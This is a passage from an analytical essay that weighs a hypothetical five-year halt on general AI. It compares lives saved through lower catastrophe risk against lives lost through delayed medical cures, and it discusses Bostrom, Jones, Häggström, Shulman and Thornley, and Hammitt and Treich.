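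That argument may work against a complaint about the original decision, but after she is born the government can still decide each month to stop dangerous work, and doing so would then protect her without replacing her with anyone else. Frick's test requires each step of a plan to be justifiable to each person at the time, so she has a claim from the moment she exists. A government that can foresee that claim has good reason to prepare for it now, just as a town that expects more children next year starts building a school.

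Children already in the womb will exist whatever the government decides, so the problem that a policy can change who is born does not arise for them. Suppose a pregnant woman of 35 has a fatal diagnosis and would live to 80 if general AI cured her. If a halt removes a 2% chance of a cure, she loses 0.9 years of expected life. Without a halt, a 1% risk of catastrophe soon would cost her baby, who would also live to 80, 0.8 years. A brother conceived the next year would have as much at stake as the baby, and it would be odd to ignore him because a halt might have led to the birth of a different boy.

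## Counting every life alike

The pregnant woman and her baby have almost the same amount at stake, and we can say so without deciding which of them is identified. We can judge what everyone else has at stake in the same way. If identified and statistical lives count equally, a government only has to estimate how many people would die with the halt and how many would die without it.

The halt lowers the chance of death by 1 percentage point for each of 8 billion people, which saves 80 million expected lives. About 310 million people will die during the five-year halt. If general AI would have saved a share *s* of them, the halt loses 310 million × *s* lives. The lives saved and lost are equal when *s* is about 26%.

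If general AI would save 2% of the dying, as stipulated, the halt would lead to 6.2 million deaths and save about 13 times as many lives. In the invented world where Amodei is largely right about medicine, the share is 23% and the halt would lead to 71 million deaths, still slightly fewer than it would prevent. If his critics are right and the share is 0.3%, it would lead to fewer than a million. Frick's theory favored the patient at 2% only because it involves comparing people one at a time, without adding up the lives at stake.

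Someone who cares more about identified patients can still use this sum. At 2%, a patient's life would have to count for more than 13 other lives before the halt did more harm than good. At 23%, it would have to count for only about 12% more than another life.

### Longer halts and smaller gains in safety

The table gives the break-even share for other halts. "Over 100%" means the halt saves more lives than it loses even if general AI would have prevented every death.

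| Cut in catastrophe risk | 1-year halt | 2-year halt | 5-year halt | 10-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 13% | 6% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 points | 65% | 32% | 13% | 6% |
| 1 point | over 100% | 65% | 26% | 13% |
| 3 points | over 100% | over 100% | 77% | 39% |

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe each year. About 0.78% of people die each year, so if general AI could prevent every death from the start, each year of a halt would have to cut that risk by at least 0.78 percentage points. If it could prevent a tenth of deaths, 0.08 points a year would be enough.

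Opponents of a pause sometimes assume that AI would prevent every death. In an online discussion in 2025, one of them supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of catastrophe. Assuming an average of 68 million deaths a year as the population ages, they calculated that the pause would kill 680 million people, or 8.3% of everyone alive, to avoid a 1% risk. On the same figures, the pause would save about 82 million expected lives, which is more than it would lose if AI would have prevented fewer than 12% of the deaths. The opponent added that even a two-year pause with the same effect on risk would lose more lives than it saved, but that is true only if AI would have prevented more than 60% of the deaths.

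The other participant in the discussion, a supporter of AI safety work in their mid-twenties, conceded that a pause is bad for people now alive if it cuts the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. This conceded too much, because even if AI prevented every death, a pause would need to cut the risk by only 0.78 points a year to break even for them. The supporter also said that slowing AI was very good for someone so young but would look much worse to someone who expected to die of old age within five years.

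### Counting years

Most people who die are old, so counting years of life instead of lives usually helps the case for the halt. If the average person alive has 40 years left, saving 80 million people preserves 3.2 billion years. If each patient cured by general AI lived another 10 years, curing all 310 million would add 3.1 billion years, so the halt would be better even if general AI could have prevented every death. If each cured patient lived another 20 years, the halt would be better only if general AI could have prevented less than about 52% of the deaths.

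General AI might also reverse aging, which could give a cured patient centuries more life. The people whom the halt saves from a catastrophe could also gain centuries, because they would be alive to receive the same treatment later. If everyone saved on either side gains an equally long life, the break-even share is again 26%. Reversing aging would therefore weaken the case for the halt mainly by raising the share of deaths that general AI could prevent, since old age causes most deaths.

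### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could do this and reaches a much bolder conclusion. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, not to someone playing Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, which soon adds up. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many healthy years.

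In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

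(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The threshold is as high as 97% because the calculation assumes that superintelligence would raise the average person's remaining life to 1,400 years. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Assuming that each extra year matters less than the one before has a smaller effect. With the curve that Bostrom takes from health economics research, the threshold falls only to about 93%.

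Governments can also wait for superintelligence to become safer, so he adds time to the model. Suppose safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research lowers the risk by more than people lose by dying before the launch. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. He sets m₀ at 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the formula gives 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, people should wait about nine years. Starting from 20%, they should wait about eight months.

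Both very fast and very slow research favor an early launch. Fast research soon makes the system safe, and slow research gives people little reason to wait. If research is slow enough, launching at once can be the best choice even with a 95% risk of killing everyone.

### How many people die while we wait

The 2.5% death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 will die this year, because most people are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom spreads their deaths evenly over time, which moves many of them into the next few years.

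Under the same formula, but with the actual death rate of about 0.78%, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, they should wait about 11 years instead of eight months, with his assumptions about superintelligence and safety research unchanged. The 11 years is a rough figure, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

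The five-year halt is still not worthwhile under his other assumptions. If it lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, then at the actual death rate, launching now gives the average person 1,330 expected years and launching in five years gives about 1,297. The halt would have to lower the risk by about 3.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. With his death rate, even removing the whole 5% would not be enough. However, both results assume that superintelligence could start today and protect people from aging immediately, which people who run clinical trials would not expect.

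### When to pause

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in several ways. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should launch it sooner. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer. He notes that few of us would accept a coin flip that either doubled our remaining years or killed us.

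His most practical conclusion is that, in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop general AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before general AI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and even use it to help with their work, so he expects safety research to advance very quickly for weeks or months and then slow down.

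The five-year halt does the opposite, because it stops work before the system exists. If he is right about the pace of research, the same five years would improve safety more if they came later. But a pause just before deployment depends on companies and governments being willing to stop when the reward is closest. It also assumes that the system is safe to study, so it is a bad plan if the catastrophe could begin in the laboratory.

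If medicine improved enough without general AI, people could reasonably wait much longer to build it. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at current rates. Narrow AI could produce such a breakthrough. One reader complained that Bostrom models this possibility and grants that it could change the best launch date considerably, but never estimates how likely it is. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that progress on longevity has been slow and that getting treatments to everyone would be hard, but he saw some hope that AI short of superintelligence would speed up progress.

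Bostrom warns that his models do not settle policy. A real pause could drive work into less careful countries or into secret military programs. Faster computers could accumulate during the pause, so that AI improved suddenly when it ended. Officials could also keep extending the pause until it became permanent. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the five-year halt lowers the risk by 1 point and a one in four chance that it raises the risk by 1 point. The average gain is half a point, and the break-even share of deaths falls from 26% to 13%. In the stipulated case, the halt would still prevent more deaths than it caused.

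### Priority for the old and the sick

So far each life, or each year of life, has counted equally. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, as prioritarians do, favors an earlier launch of superintelligence. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if it kills everyone and more to gain if it works. The old and the sick may also die before a safer version is ready.

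The old are worse off than the young in years left to live, but better off in years already lived. He thinks comparing years already lived is a mistake. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because she has lived fewer years.

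He prefers to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich countries this also favors the old, because children will probably benefit from decades of medical progress that came too late for people who are now about 80.

He also considers the view that a life is complete after about 70 years. On that view, an 80-year-old would gain little from a longer life and a child would lose most of hers by dying, so people should wait much longer for superintelligence. He replies that old age looks unattractive because it now brings illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to cure. Even today, old people value their lives more than others suppose. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. People deciding on their behalf guessed that they would give up more.

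This is a good reply to anyone who thinks old people's lives are worth little. But when he ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence, he leaves out the people the launch might kill. A child who died in the catastrophe at five would have had a far shorter life than an 80-year-old who died waiting for a cure. Under Adler's method, which judges lives by how they turn out, that child would be among the worst off. So giving priority to the worse off doesn't clearly favor the sick.

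Even if it does, few people who believe in giving priority to the worse off would accept the 13-to-1 weighting that the stipulated 2% requires. If general AI would save 23% of the dying, a modest priority would be enough.

Bostrom warns that if the people with power over a launch are never very old or very sick, they will tend to prefer waiting. By the time they are old, younger people who also prefer waiting may have replaced them, so the cures might never come.

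### Consent, preferences and mass death

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström interprets Bostrom as arguing for a position that Häggström calls abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, though Bostrom's earlier work on future generations helped to found longtermism. Häggström also thinks readers will remember the enthusiasm for speed, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out the implications of one perspective.

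Bostrom grants in the online discussion that people may quote the paper this way, as they have much of his other work, but he defends studying one perspective at a time. When a commenter said that governments do care about future people, Bostrom answered that they spend far more on the present population than on problems such as nuclear waste, and often leave their successors with large debts. That may show how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they are right to favor the present population.

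Häggström's stronger objection is about what living people want. He suspects that if you asked someone what risk of dying in 2030 she would accept for a good chance of living to 1,000, she would find even 1% absurd. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly replied to Bostrom that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. He thinks the surgery comparison works only if a planner decides when to operate and ignores what the patient wants.

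Bostrom expects some of these wishes to roughly cancel, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and a young man might prefer an earlier one for his parents' sake. This doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue, which both of them may have. On the other hand, an immediate reaction to living for a thousand years isn't strong evidence, because the hospital study suggests that people often misjudge how much they would value extra life until they are old.

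Häggström also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

A commenter found a more disturbing implication in one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the risk to be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model rates a 97% risk of killing everyone the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous, but the gamble is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody alive to rebuild.

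He answered that the simplest model shows when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that choosing people to kill may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same. He also noted that people who care about equal outcomes may object to a plan that kills some so that others gain. These are fair replies, but they bring back the questions about harm and distribution that the model leaves out.

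Other commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's quality weights are always positive, so his model can't represent a life that is worse than none. If the halt made such outcomes less likely, counting lives would understate its value.

### The price of a small risk

Economists can also put a price on catastrophe risk using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, that value is $10 million. Researchers estimate it from surveys, what people pay for products like smoke alarms, and the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs.

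In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) uses this value to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. About $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years comes to about $250,000 a year, six times what the average American consumes. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when first used. Jones finds that if extra wealth adds less and less to people's lives, they should accept a risk of only about 5%. Even infinite wealth would justify only about 7%, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a life.

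If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the acceptable risk would rise from about 5% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and lower extinction risk are "in the same units", so a longer life does not lose its value as people grow richer. On his assumptions, the strongest reason to accept the danger of AI is that it might prevent ordinary deaths.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, so the 29% doesn't settle whether the halt is justified. He notes that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered. Like Bostrom, he treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and he says that anyone who finds extinction worse would accept less risk. His results also depend heavily on figures nobody knows. In a simpler model where people value wealth more, they should run the AI for 40 years if it carries a 1% risk of extinction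 each year, but not at all if the risk is 2%.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask what a government should spend to protect its own citizens, without relying on concern for later generations. They consider a program that includes AI safety research, better detection of new diseases and measures against nuclear war. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

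A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five in nine people, so lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley use its lowest figure, $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. Americans already alive would get about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share is worth $517 billion, more than the program costs.

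Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 0.1 points is a judgment, and their only defense of it is that it is a low bar. But the benefits to Americans now alive would exceed the cost even if the true figure were 0.08 points. For patients, spending money has a great advantage over halting AI because it delays no cures. If research could achieve part of the 1-point cut, a government could halt AI for less time. Shulman and Thornley also warn that very cautious rules on technology could deprive living people of cures for diseases.

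The same method would put an enormous price on the five-year halt. At the official $11.8 million per life, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $118,000 to each American. Most people could not pay that much, and the official figure comes from much smaller risks, often around one in 10,000. The method therefore supports spending hundreds of billions of dollars on safety more strongly than it supports any particular price for the halt.

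### When the patient can name her price

A government that assigns the same value to every life treats identified and statistical victims alike. But cost-benefit analysis, in theory, measures what each affected person would pay, and dying people may pay more than healthy ones for the same reduction in risk, because money is of little use to someone who expects to die before spending it. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect.

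Suppose two women, one healthy and one dying, each have $100,000 and no heirs. The healthy woman might pay $5,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, and the dying woman might pay $90,000 for a 2% chance of a cure. The dying woman is offering nine times as much per expected life saved. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, cite an objection to spending more public money on people like her on this basis, which is that the money may be worth little to her but could still help other people.

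The patient's advantage could be greater still if analysts asked how much money she would accept to give up her chance. Money may be no use to her, so no amount might be enough. In 1978 the philosopher John Broome described the extreme case, a project that will kill one person. If nobody knows who it will be, everyone may accept a small payment for the risk. If the analysts then learn the victim's name, no payment will satisfy that person, and the same project counts as infinitely bad.

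Hammitt and Treich show that a milder version of this problem arises even when nobody is certain to die. Learning that some people face more risk than others can lead analysts to reject a project that would raise total well-being. But they find that cost-benefit analysis does not systematically favor identified people. The result depends on whether the new information concerns people's existing risk or the change the project would cause, and on whether analysts ask what people would pay or what compensation they would demand.

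They suggest politics may explain why governments often seem to favor identified people anyway. The law can also favor them. A mining company director who refuses to pay to rescue a trapped man may face prosecution, even if the company has spent large sums on preventing accidents.

In judging the halt, it seems better to give every life the same value, as government agencies usually do. Otherwise the decision would depend on how much money patients have and whether they have anyone to leave it to.

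### How many deaths general AI would prevent

The calculations differ mostly because their authors expect different medical gains. The table compares several assumptions about the share of all deaths that general AI would prevent. The second row shows what would happen if cancer deaths, which are about 10 million of the 62 million deaths each year, fell by 95%, as Amodei hopes, and nothing else changed.

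| Effect of general AI on medicine | Share of deaths prevented | Lives lost to a five-year delay | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stipulated 2% | 2% | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| Cancer deaths fall by 95% | 15% | 48 million | 0.6 points |
| The death rate halves, as Jones supposes | 50% | 155 million | 1.9 points |
| Everyone is as safe as a healthy 20-year-old, as Bostrom supposes | 91% | 282 million | 3.5 points |

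The assumed 1-point cut is enough in the first two rows but not in the others. So even a government that expects general AI to nearly end cancer could save lives on average by halting for five years. If it also expects AI to cure heart disease and slow aging, it should probably go ahead with AI.

The 2% in the first row also covers only people who will die during the halt, and the delay could lead to far more deaths afterward. Suppose general AI would take ten years to have its full effect on medicine and would then prevent half of all deaths. A five-year halt would push this back by five years. Few of the people who died during the halt would otherwise have been cured, but by the time medicine caught up, about 155 million people who would otherwise have been saved would have died, most of them after the halt ended.

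This is the most serious objection to the simple sum, and it applies even if the critics are right that trials will be slow. One reply is that narrow AI and ordinary research might find some of the same cures in the meantime. Another is that general AI might progress faster after the halt because computers and data would have improved, making the delay to medicine shorter than five years. If the delay were two years, about 62 million people would die because of the halt, which is still fewer than it would be expected to save.

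The number of lives that general AI would save is also linked to how dangerous it is. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten our existence if it is powerful enough to transform living standards. Suppose general AI is equally likely to be powerful or weak. If it is powerful, it will prevent 40% of deaths, and a halt will cut the risk by 2 percentage points, saving 160 million lives but losing 124 million. If it is weak, it will do little good or harm, so a halt will make almost no difference. Someone who expects AI to be too weak to cure cancer therefore has little reason to fear a halt, but may have little reason to want one.
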